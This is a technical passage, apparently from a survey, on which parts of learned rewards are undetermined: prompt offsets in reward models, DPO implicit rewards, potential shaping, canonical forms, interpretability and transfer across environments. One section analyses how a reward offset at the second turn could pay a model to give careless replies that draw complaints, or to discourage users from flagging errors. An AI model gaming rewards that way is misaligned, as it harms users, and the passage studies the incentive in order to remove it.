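An option that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. The reward model is typically a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

If we add a prompt-only term f(x) to every score, it cancels from the difference between any two, so scores of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as scores of 2 and 1. Since the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in scores, two reward models that predict the same probabilities for every pair of responses must also have the same score differences. Their scores can therefore differ only by a constant for each prompt, which we will call the prompt's offset.

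The offset does no harm when a language model writes one reply per prompt, because the prompt is fixed before the model acts. It does not change which of several responses scores highest. As shown earlier, it also does not change the best policy under a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several responses. But a developer who weighs the score against a drift penalty also needs the sizes of the differences between scores, since doubling them changes the best policy.

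### A language model as its own reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the cancellation to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take the earlier formula for the best policy π* under a drift penalty and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

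Here π₀ is the starting model, β is the penalty's weight, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, but β ln Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry formula. A developer can therefore replace π* with the model being trained, π, and adjust π until it predicts the raters' choices. The remaining term, β ln(π/π₀), is the model's implicit reward.

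Among rewards that differ by a term that depends only on the prompt, exactly one has this form, because the probabilities under π must add up to 1. In the earlier example, rewards of 1 and 0 raised the better response's share from 10% to 23%. The implicit rewards are ln(0.232/0.1) = 0.84 and ln(0.768/0.9) = −0.16, which still differ by 1. Rewards of 6 and 5 would lead to the same policy and so to the same implicit rewards.

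The implicit reward is unique, but it still can't be compared across prompts because its offset depends on the starting model. Its average over the starting model's responses is −β KL(π₀‖π), or −0.06 in the example. The average is therefore lowest on the prompts where training has changed the model most.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) use this in *From r to Q* to explain why DPO often makes the preferred responses less probable. Developers commonly fine-tune the starting model on those responses before DPO. The preferred responses are then typical of the starting model, so their average implicit reward has to fall below zero as the model changes. The gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses can still widen.

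### Scores on different prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, keeping the highest-scoring responses from a pool that covers many prompts. Suppose the responses to one prompt score 3 and 2, and those to another score 1 and 0. The top two come from the first prompt. Adding 2.5 to the second prompt's offset raises its scores to 3.5 and 2.5, and the top two then come from different prompts. Both sets of scores fit the comparisons equally well.

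In practice, the offsets that such a filter sorts prompts by follow a pattern, though in principle they could be meaningless. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models. They then applied a linear formula to a numerical representation of each prompt to predict each model's average score on it. On new prompts, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variation under one reward model and 22% to 45% under two others.

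Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that a reward model learns a single scale because its training data contain many prompts with only a few responses each. Predictability alone doesn't show that the scale measures quality, because a reward model that scored every mathematics prompt too low would also be predictable.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4 to test the quality of the responses that reward models score highest. They pooled the responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores from each of six open reward models. These selections had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, while a random selection would average 2.83.

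They then centred each score by subtracting the average score of twelve separately generated reference responses to the same prompt. This preserves the ranking within every prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The three models trained on pairwise preferences lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, so their per-prompt offsets contained useful information even though their training objective did not require it.

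However, the offsets are a poor measure of quality. On a second dataset, differences between prompts accounted for an estimated 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores but almost none of the variation in human ratings.

### Ways to determine the offset

Absolute ratings determine the offset because a model trained to match them is penalised when its average score on a prompt differs from the average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the effect of this part of the penalty by training otherwise matched models with and without it. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, including it raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.12 points. But the model without it ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), so a benchmark that tests only such rankings would have given the worse filter a higher score. A preliminary experiment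 found no difference between language models fine-tuned on data filtered with raw and with centred scores, so the benefit for later training is unproven.

Users' reactions can serve as ratings too. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sorted the messages that followed chatbot responses into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and trained a reward model to predict the level. On 948 held-out responses to different prompts, the model separated well-received from badly received responses better than conventional reward models did. However, the test data came from the same collection of conversations as the training data and were labelled in a similar way, which may have favoured the model. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, its selection averaged 3.24, within the range of the other models.

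Raters could also compare responses to different prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the Bradley–Terry model puts a fixed set of items on one scale only if comparisons connect them all. If raters compare mathematics answers only with each other and programming answers only with each other, the data don't determine how the two groups compare. If every response has its own score, connecting 1,000 prompts takes at least 999 comparisons across prompts, and averaging out the raters' noise takes many more.

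*Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out that such comparisons make sense only if people judge all responses on a common scale. This is plausible for responses to two wordings of the same question, but it is less clear how a rater should compare a good poem with a good tax calculation.

### Combining reward models and choosing language models

A developer who distrusts a single reward model may train several and use the lowest of their scores, so that a response must score well on all of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) warn in *Helping or Herding?* that arbitrary offsets in the models' scores make the minimum and the median meaningless. The table shows three reward models' scores for two responses to one prompt.

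| | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Model 2 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Model 3 | 1 | 2 | B |
| Lowest score | 1 | 0 | A |
| Lowest score after subtracting 5 from Model 3's scores | −4 | −3 | B |

Subtracting 5 from Model 3's scores has no effect on comparisons, but it means that Model 3 alone determines the minimum. Similarly, if the offsets are widely spaced, the model with the middle offset determines the median. The mean is safe for choosing between responses to one prompt, because the average of several offsets is just another offset. Here it favours A by 1 in both cases. But subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean can treat differences in offset as disagreement. For example, if one model scores A and B at 2 and 0 and another scores them at 12 and 10, both put A ahead by 2, which is all the comparisons determine, yet their scores for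 each response are 10 apart.

Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. This lets scores from different reward models be compared on the same prompt. Scores for different prompts still can't be compared, because two excellent responses to one prompt and two poor responses to another both end up centred near zero.

Reward models can disagree in ways that an offset can't explain. In their experiments, two reward models built on separately pretrained networks scored different responses highest among the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Adding the same offset to all 16 scores would not change which response scored highest.

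Offsets also cancel when a system routes each prompt to one of several language models. Hasanaliyev and colleagues choose the model with the highest predicted score after subtracting a penalty for computing cost. If a large model's predicted score is 1.5, a small model's is 1.2 and the large model's penalty is 0.5 higher, the small model gets the prompt. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the choice.

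Their predictors must also predict the offset. But if developers fit the same linear method to the same prompts for every model, any error in predicting the offset is the same for all of them, so it cancels too when the models are compared. The routing earned more reward for its cost than sending every prompt to one model. If a rule instead used the large model whenever the small one's predicted score fell below 1, the error would not cancel, because the rule compares a single model's score with a fixed number.

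When language models are ranked over many prompts, averaging their score differences can give the wrong overall win rate. Suppose model A scores 3 points higher than model B on one prompt and 1 point lower on another. Its average lead of 1 corresponds to a 73% win rate, but its win rates on the two prompts are 95% and 27%, which average 61%. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) therefore averages predicted win rates across prompts and fits new scores to the result.

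### When a reply helps to write the next prompt

A model has no control over the first prompt in a conversation, but its reply can influence the second. A reward model scores the second reply given the conversation so far, including the first reply and the user's reaction to it. Peng and colleagues classified 10,000 follow-up messages from real conversations and found that about 17% contained negative feedback on the previous response, such as pointing out an error.

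Suppose a careful first reply scores 1 and draws a complaint 20% of the time, while a careless one scores 0 and draws a complaint 70% of the time. The reply to a complaint is equally good in every case and would score 0, but the reward model adds an offset of 3 to any response to a complaint. Raters always compare two responses to the same complaint, so their choices cannot reveal the offset.

| First reply | Score for the first reply | Expected offset at the second turn | Expected total |
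|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Careless | 0 | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 | 2.1 |

If developers train the model on the sum of the two scores, it has an incentive to be careless. The careless reply loses 1 point but raises the chance of a complaint by 0.5, so any offset above 2 is enough to make it the better choice. An offset of −3 would favour the careful reply, but it would also reward the model for discouraging users from pointing out real errors. The offset works like the survival bonus for the forecaster whose report could affect the restaurant.

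Developers can remove the incentive in several ways, each with a cost:

- They can train each reply only on its own score. The model then has no reason to ask a clarifying question that would improve its next answer.
- They can centre the second score on reference replies to the same second prompt. This also removes any real difference in how well the conversation is going.
- They can ask raters to compare whole conversations that start from the same prompt. The offset then affects the totals being compared, so the raters' choices determine it, but each judgement takes longer.

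Subtracting the group mean in GRPO removes the second prompt's offset only if all the responses in a group share that prompt. If the model samples whole conversations from the first prompt, the second prompts differ and their offsets remain.

### Rewards for single tokens

Writing a single response is also a sequence of decisions, in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends when the response does. If raters judge a response by the undiscounted sum of its token rewards, potential shaping with a potential of zero at the end lowers the total of every response to a prompt by the same amount, Φ(prompt). Because this amount depends only on the prompt, comparisons of whole responses cannot show which tokens earned the reward.

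DPO nevertheless gives every token a reward. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues show that

β ln[π*(a|s)/π₀(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the best expected total from state s onwards, after the drift penalty. The right-hand side is the original reward with potential shaping, using V as the potential.

For example, let β be 1 and let each response have two tokens. The starting model chooses X or Y first and then G or B, each with probability one half. The response XG is worth 2 to raters, and the others are worth 0.

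| Response | Original reward, given at the end | DPO reward for the first token | DPO reward for the second token | DPO total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XG | 2 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| XB | 0 | 0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 |
| YG or YB | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |

Every total is 0.95 lower than the original reward, so both versions predict the same choices. The first token of XG gets 0.48 because it makes the valuable ending possible, although raters never judged that token separately.

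Rafailov and colleagues illustrate such rewards with a summary of a post about a job offer, in which they changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The token rewards of a DPO-trained model highlighted both errors and changed little elsewhere. This is a single example, but it shows how token rewards can help locate a mistake. The token rewards depend on DPO's choice of potential, though, and a reward model that gave the whole reward at the last token would fit the same comparisons.

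### Rewards read from logits

A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, then exponentiates and rescales the logits to get probabilities. The best policy under an entropy bonus converts its Q-values to probabilities in the same way, so any language model is the best policy for some reward, with its logits as the Q-values. That reward is not unique, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 7 and 6 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 1. Rafailov and colleagues note that such shifts change the derived reward only by potential shaping.

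Some researchers use this to extract rewards from ordinary language models without any preference data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the result an "endogenous reward", and *LC-ERD* (2026) derives it in the same way. For each token a, it has the form that Cao and colleagues found for a maximum-entropy agent, without discounting:

r(s, a) = α ln π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′),

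where α is the weight of the entropy bonus and V(s) follows from the logits.

Along a response, every value of V cancels except the first, so the total is

V(prompt) + α ln π(y|x).

The endogenous reward of a complete response is thus α times its log probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. It therefore ranks complete responses to the same prompt in the same order as the model's probabilities do.

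Treating this number as a measure of quality relies on the survey's stated assumption that the training text came from near-optimal experts. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues give an example of why this can fail. If half of all people believe a misconception, developers want a model to know about it but not repeat it in half of its answers. If the misconception were as common in the training text as the truth, it would receive the same endogenous reward.

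### Whole episodes and fragments

Comparisons determine more about the reward if raters can also judge parts of an episode. Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data from raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model and judge by discounted reward. They prove that comparisons of whole episodes cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, as long as every starting state has the same potential. Comparisons of fragments of any length determine the reward of every possible transition exactly.

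The two results allow comparisons between episodes with different starting states. If raters compare only episodes with the same starting state, as they do when comparing responses to one prompt, the potential can also differ between starting states, which is where the prompt-only term comes from.

Fragments are so informative because a rater can compare a single move with an empty fragment, whose reward is 0. The logarithm of the odds that the rater prefers the move is then the move's reward, scaled by the known noise level. Fragments can also reveal shaping in the earlier example, where a learner in state A can quit or move to B and finish there.

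| Choice | Chance that a rater prefers it, original reward | Chance after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to B and finishing, over quitting | 60% (0.9 against 0.5) | 60% (−1.1 against −1.5) |
| Only moving to B, over quitting | 38% (0 against 0.5) | 98% (2.5 against −1.5) |

This works only if raters count the reward inside a fragment and ignore where the fragment leads. A person who sees the learner arrive at B may approve because the learner is about to finish. If raters instead judged each move by its advantage, they would prefer moving to B 60% of the time under both rewards, and shaping would again be undetectable. The comparisons are also unnatural for text, since few people could say how much better the first word of an answer is than no words.

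Both results also depend on the raters making mistakes, because raters who never erred would reveal only the order of the returns. For the delivery robot, they would prefer reaching the depot by the short road (10) to reaching it by the long road (9), and either to landing in the ditch (0). Returns of 10, 5 and 0 fit the same order, but they make the short road, with its 80% chance of success, better than the long road by 8 to 5. Skalse and colleagues conclude that error-free comparisons are not enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance.

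## Which parts of a learned reward carry no information about behaviour?

Some of the numbers in a learned reward reflect the goal behind the behaviour or comparisons used to learn it, and others are arbitrary results of the learning method. In a fixed environment, four parts of a reward can change without affecting how it ranks policies. The table shows what else stays the same when each part changes, and under what condition.

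| Part of the reward | Ranking of all policies | Noisy learner's behaviour | Course of training | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Same | Same | Can change | The discount factor stays the same |
| Spread across next states | Same | Same | Can change | The transition probabilities stay the same |
| Rewards on unreachable transitions | Same | Same | Same | The transitions stay unreachable |
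| Overall scale | Same | Changes | Can change | The scale factor is positive |

If the delivery robot can't reach the airport by any road from its junction, a reward of a million for parking at the airport has no effect even on training, because the robot never receives it. The scale of a reward is uninformative only to someone who just needs to know how the reward ranks behaviours.

### The advantage as a canonical form

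An analyst can remove the first two parts together by choosing any fixed policy π and replacing the reward R with the advantage under π,

A(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where V(s) is the expected return from state s under π, and S′ is the next state. This formula shapes R with V as the potential and then averages over the next states. If someone had already shaped R with a potential Φ, V would be lower by Φ in every state, and the two changes would cancel. Successor redistribution has no effect either, because it leaves the averages alone.

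Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same advantages under π exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and successor redistribution. The advantage is therefore a canonical form, one representative for all the rewards that differ only in these two ways. The table gives the advantages for the learner that can quit in state A or move to B and finish, under a policy that takes each action in A with probability 1/2.

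| | Original reward | Reward shaped with Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Moving to B | 0 | 2.5 |
| Finishing from B | 1 | −4 |
| Value of A | 0.7 | −1.3 |
| Value of B | 1 | −4 |
| **Advantage of quitting** | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| **Advantage of moving to B** | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Advantage of finishing** | 0 | 0 |

The rewards have identical advantages, even though they look unrelated. A different fixed policy would give different advantages. For example, if the policy always quits, quitting has an advantage of 0 and moving to B has an advantage of 0.4. Either policy works as long as the analyst uses it for every reward.

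The other two parts are easier to remove. The analyst can leave out states the learner cannot reach and divide all the advantages by the largest one, which here gives −1 for quitting and 1 for moving.

Averaging over next states makes the advantages specific to one set of transition probabilities. An analyst who may need the reward in another environment can skip the averaging and keep R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s). Shaping R leaves this quantity unchanged too. It is also a shaped version of R, so it ranks policies as R does in every environment with the same discount factor.

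### Shaping as a gradient

In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner and colleagues use an analogy with physics to derive another canonical form. The energy a hiker needs to climb against gravity depends on the heights of the start and end, not on the path between them. Physicists describe a force with this property as the gradient of a potential. Potential shaping has the same property, so Jenner and colleagues call γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) the discounted gradient of Φ. The return along a path then corresponds to a line integral, which adds up a force along a route.

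The analogy gives a local test for whether an added term is potential shaping. The "curl" of a reward compares two routes of two moves each between the same pair of states. Under potential shaping, both routes earn the same. Suppose a designer adds 1 for every move east and 2 for every move north on a grid, with γ = 0.9. Going east and then north earns 1 + 1.8 = 2.8, while going north and then east earns 2 + 0.9 = 2.9, so the bonus isn't potential shaping. Without discounting, both routes would earn 3. Jenner and colleagues prove that a term with zero curl is potential shaping if any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves that lead to a common state.

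The converse of the shaping theorem also applies when the designer knows that some transitions are impossible, such as a robot on a grid jumping between distant squares. Potential shaping is still the only safe added term if the designer can't rule out that the learner can choose which of the possible next states it reaches.

The canonical form is defined using the "divergence" of a reward at a state. With equal weights, the divergence is the sum of the rewards on transitions out of the state minus γ times the sum of the rewards on transitions into it. Every reward is the sum of a shaping term and exactly one reward whose divergence is zero everywhere. This divergence-free reward is the canonical form, and it has the smallest sum of squares of all the rewards that differ from it by shaping.

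In the example, if we keep the potential at zero where an episode ends, the divergence-free reward is −0.142 for quitting, 0.142 for moving to B and 0.128 for finishing. The rewards for leaving A add up to zero, and the 0.128 for leaving B equals 0.9 × 0.142. We can calculate these numbers from just a list of the possible transitions and a weight for each, without a policy or transition probabilities.

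### Simplifying a reward before reading it

Researchers began to inspect learned rewards directly because a trained policy can fail even when its reward is right. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid world, where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square. They then inspected the network with saliency maps, which show which parts of an image most affect a network's output. The prediction should have depended on whether the agent had covered the goal, but the maps suggested that it depended only on whether a goal was still visible afterwards.

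Michaud and colleagues confirmed this with artificial images. When they removed the goal, the network predicted a reward close to 1. When they added a second goal and the agent reached one of them, the network predicted about 0. Yet in a new grid with two goals, agents trained on this faulty reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one. The network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less everywhere else, which was enough to make reaching a goal worthwhile.

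The inspection had found a real error that didn't affect behaviour in that grid but could affect it elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues point out that if some object made all the goals disappear, the learned reward would send the agent to that object. They conclude that existing tools respond to many changes in a reward that have no effect on the best policy.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, try to remove such changes before displaying the reward. They search for the potential that makes the shaped reward as simple as possible. One measure of simplicity is the average absolute reward, which favours rewards that are mostly zero, and another is the average difference between successive rewards, which favours smooth ones. The table shows the example reward simplified using the first measure, alongside the other forms.

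| Form of the reward | Quitting | Moving to B | Finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped | −1.5 | 2.5 | −4 |
| Advantage under a coin toss | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Divergence-free | −0.142 | 0.142 | 0.128 |
| Mostly zero | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

In every row, moving to B and finishing returns 0.4 more than quitting, apart from rounding. The last row is the easiest to read, but it could mislead someone trying to work out what the designer intended, because it puts the whole reward on a move that the designer did not reward. The simplest form also isn't always unique. The absolute values of the advantages also add up to 0.4, so the first measure alone does not distinguish the advantages from the last row.

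Jenner and Gleave disguised simple grid-world rewards with shaping, and their simplification method recovered something close to the originals, even when the potentials were random. Rewards learned from data were harder to simplify. In the grid world, those learned from preference comparisons stayed noisy, and those learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true reward. In Mountain Car, the simplified rewards were much easier to follow but still noisy. Jenner and Gleave interpret the remaining noise as real error in what the networks had learned, because shaping could not remove it.

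They also warn that training on the original reward and on the simplified version may lead to different policies.

### Reading reward models for language

When a language model writes one response per prompt, an offset that its reward model adds to the score of every response to the same prompt carries no information about behaviour. The reward model usually computes a score as w·h plus a constant, where h is the network's last internal representation of the prompt and response, and w is a fixed vector of weights. The difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is therefore w·(h₁ − h₂). An analyst can avoid the offset by explaining these differences instead of single scores.

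*reward-lens* (2026) is an open-source library built around the vector w. It adapts tools that trace a text-generating model's predictions back to parts of the network, so that they trace a reward score instead. Its developers tested it on two widely used reward models, with about 695 pairs of preferred and rejected responses for each model.

Other projects use sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an internal representation as a combination of a few features from a large set. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model, so each score can be traced to a few features. *SAFER* (2025) compares preferred and rejected responses to the same prompts to find features related to safety, then tests those features by using them to corrupt or clean the preference data. A feature that is equally active in every response to a prompt would only add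 to the offset, however large its share of the score.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) uses ten open reward models to score every possible one-token response to prompts about human values. Models trained for similar purposes differed substantially, and the models overvalued common tokens. The scores also depended strongly on how a prompt was worded. Rewording a prompt affects which response is picked as best only if it changes how the tokens rank.

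### What a change of environment brings back

How rewards are spread across next states matters again once the transition probabilities change, as in the flooded road example. By Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues, described earlier, redistributing the rewards can produce any average reward wherever the new probabilities differ from the old ones.

For example, suppose a machine starts each day running, and an operator runs it carefully or fast. The reward is 1 if the machine is still running at the end of the day and 0 if it has stopped. In the training environment, it is still running with probability 0.9 after careful use and 0.6 after fast use. In the new environment, the machine is older, and these probabilities fall to 0.8 and 0.5. The average reward is 0.3 higher for careful use in both environments. We now choose new average rewards that reverse this order, with 0 for careful use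 and 1 for fast use.

For careful use, the learned rewards x (running) and y (stopped) must satisfy

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9 and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0,

which gives x = 1.8 and y = −7.2. The same calculation for fast use gives −1 and 3.

| Action | Learned reward if running | Learned reward if stopped | Average in training (true, learned) | Average afterwards (true, learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.8 | −7.2 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0 |
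| Fast | −1 | 3 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.5, 1 |

No behaviour in the training environment can rule out the learned reward, but it favours the worse action in the new environment. The theorem's proof solves the same two equations for every state and action. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions can't be multiples of each other, since each sums to 1.

A learning method may select a simpler reward than this one. But the theorem means that the data cannot provide the guarantee, so it has to come from an assumption about the reward or from further observations.

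### Normalised payoffs in economics

Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, where they infer the payoffs behind a series of decisions. They can learn only the differences between options from choices, so they often set one option's payoff to zero in every state. The resulting model still describes the observed choices, but it can make wrong predictions about a new policy.

A firm can sell its equipment now for 5, or operate for another year at a profit of 1 and then sell for 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, operating is worth 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5 more than selling now. An economist who sets the sale price to zero will infer a yearly profit of 0.5, which explains the firm's choices as well as the true values do.

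| | Gain from operating, true payoffs | Gain from operating, normalised payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Observed conditions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New subsidy of 0.2 for operating | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| New rule that leaves half of next year's sellers without a buyer | −1.75 | 0.5 |

The normalised model correctly predicts the effect of the subsidy, but it wrongly predicts that firms will keep operating under the new rule. They would sell at once.

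The normalised payoffs are the true ones after shaping with a potential of 5 while the firm has equipment it can sell. The prediction fails even though shaping is safe in every environment, because the economist's payoff for operating is incomplete. The shaped payoff is 0.5 if the firm will find a buyer and 1 − 5 = −4 if it won't, but the economist recorded only the 0.5 because every firm in the data found a buyer. As with the advantage, the error comes from averaging the shaping term over the old transition probabilities.

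Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues studied which predictions about new policies can be identified even though the payoffs cannot. In the example, a prediction can be identified if the policy adds a known amount to a payoff, but not if it changes the chance of a sale.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

One remedy is to assume that the reward depends only on the current state. This rules out successor redistribution and usually most potential shaping. Justin Fu and colleagues used this assumption in 2018 in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a state-only reward and a separate shaping term, then discards the shaping term. They wanted a "disentangled" reward. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines this as a reward with the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transition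 probabilities considered.

The remedy works only if the environment is rich enough. Suppose two state-only rewards lead to the same noisy behaviour. They differ by γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s) for some potential Φ, and this difference cannot depend on the action because neither reward does. So all the actions in a state must lead to the same average potential. If transitions are deterministic, Φ must be equal at all the states that can follow s. When enough of these sets of next states overlap, Φ must be the same everywhere, and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

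At the other extreme, the actions may have no effect on the next state. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes an agent that earns 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other, but moves between them at random whatever it does. The agent has no reason to prefer one action over another, so its behaviour fits the opposite reward just as well. If it later gains control over its movements, a policy trained on the opposite reward will avoid the state that actually earns 1.

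The assumption that the reward depends only on the state may also be false. For example, a reward that subtracts the fuel used by each action also depends on the action. Skalse and colleagues note that a designer can always add states that record such details, but an observer may have no data about them.

### Observing behaviour in several environments

Another remedy is to watch agents with the same reward in different environments. Suppose our noisy learner in state A can still quit for 0.5 but tends to move to B instead. It may do so because it gets 1 for finishing, 0.9 for arriving at B, or 0.9 for setting off towards B whether or not it arrives. The table gives the value of setting off under each explanation. In the second column, half of all attempts fail and end the episode with no further reward.

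| Explanation | Original environment | Half of attempts fail | Discount factor of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for finishing | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 for arriving at B | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 for setting off | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the original environment, all three rewards predict the same behaviour. But when attempts can fail, a learner with either of the first two rewards prefers to quit, while a learner with the third still sets off.

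The first two explanations differ by potential shaping, so changing the transition probabilities can never distinguish them, and confusing them does no harm in any environment with a discount factor of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.4, however, they predict different choices. Skalse and Abate prove that if data can't distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping, a reward learned from that data is not guaranteed to work under a new discount factor. Cao and colleagues show that observing agents with two different discount factors can determine the reward up to a constant.

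The theorems about several environments usually assume that the reward depends only on the state and action, which rules out the second explanation. With n states, each environment then leaves n numbers undetermined, as in Cao and colleagues' proof. After observing two environments, the only changes that remain possible are those that count as shaping in both. Adding a constant to every reward always does. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, nothing else does exactly when the matrix

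[E − γP₀, E − γP₁]

has rank 2n − 1, a condition due to Paul Rolland and colleagues. E assigns each state's potential to all its actions, and P₀ and P₁ average the potential over the next states in the two environments. Knowing the reward up to a constant is what an analyst needs for exact transfer to a whole range of new transition probabilities.

### When the environments are too similar

The rank condition assumes that the analyst knows the agents' policies exactly. With limited data, two environments can satisfy it and still be too similar for the analyst to estimate the reward accurately. In the example, let z be the unknown reward for finishing. If a fraction p of attempts succeed in the second environment, the value of setting off differs between the two environments by 0.9(1 − p)z. If the analyst's estimate of this difference could be wrong by 0.02, the estimate of z could be wrong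 by about 0.04 when p = 0.5, but by about 2.2 when p = 0.99.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure similarity by the angle θ between the two sets of undetectable changes, leaving out the constant that they share. If both observed agents are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, then a policy trained on that reward in any new environment loses at most an amount proportional to

ε/sin²(θ/2).

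For small angles, halving θ therefore makes the bound about four times as large. The constant of proportionality is often large too, so the bound describes a worst case. A reward learned in one environment also transfers approximately to others that are similar enough, because an error that doesn't affect behaviour in the first environment then has almost no effect in the others.

They tested this with agents in two grid worlds where wind pushes the agent off course, one with a north wind and one with an east wind. They varied the chance of a gust from 1% to 100% and the number of demonstrations from a thousand to a million. More frequent gusts made the two worlds more different, and the learned rewards then worked better in two new worlds, one with a south wind and one without wind but with the agent's controls rearranged.

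### Choosing where to observe

If demonstrations are hard to collect and environments are easy to change, an analyst can choose the most informative environments. Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh (2017) showed that a learner that chooses the tasks can identify the reward if it sees the agent's full policy in each one. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to a limited number of demonstrations in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

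The method first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After the first phase, the guaranteed worst-case loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments.

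Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes with three goals of different value. A version without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In those mazes the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally rewarding. This information carried over to other mazes.

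Another test used randomly generated environments and compared the worst loss over 1,000 new ones after 100 demonstrations. The loss was 0.13 when the method chose the environments, 0.20 when it cycled through them and 0.24 when it used only one. Choosing gave no advantage when all the environments revealed the same information. These experiments used small environments, and the method was given the demonstrators' noise level. Collecting more demonstrations also cannot reveal a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and not knowing that part can cause errors in any new environment where it affects behaviour.

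## How can two reward functions be compared?

Once an analyst can remove the parts of a reward that don't affect behaviour, they can measure how far apart two rewards are. A developer might want to compare a learned reward with the true one on a test task, or two reward models trained on different data. The traditional method is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this takes a lot of computation, doesn't show whether bad behaviour comes from the reward or from a failure of training, and tests only one environment. A reward that leads to the right behaviour in that environment can favour the wrong behaviour in another. The delivery robot's parking bonus, for example, would do this if the long road closed.

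Comparing the numbers directly avoids training, but the raw numbers can mislead.

### Two reward models that agree

The table shows two reward models' scores for two responses to each of two prompts.

| | Prompt 1, first response | Prompt 1, second response | Prompt 2, first response | Prompt 2, second response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Model B | 11 | 13 | −5 | −8 |
| Model A, minus its mean for the prompt | −1 | 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
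| Model B, minus its mean for the prompt | −1 | 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Models A and B agree perfectly once we subtract each prompt's mean score. B's scores are A's scores plus 10 on one prompt and minus 10 on the other, and preference comparisons leave such prompt-only terms undetermined. Because of these terms, the correlation between the raw scores is −0.38, which misleadingly suggests that the models disagree.

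Correlating raw scores can also hide disagreement. Suppose two reward models each score two responses to each of two prompts. If one model's scores are (101, 103) and (5, 2), and the other's are (103, 101) and (2, 5), the correlation is above 0.99, although the models rank the responses to both prompts in opposite orders.

Researchers have proposed several distances between rewards that follow the same recipe:

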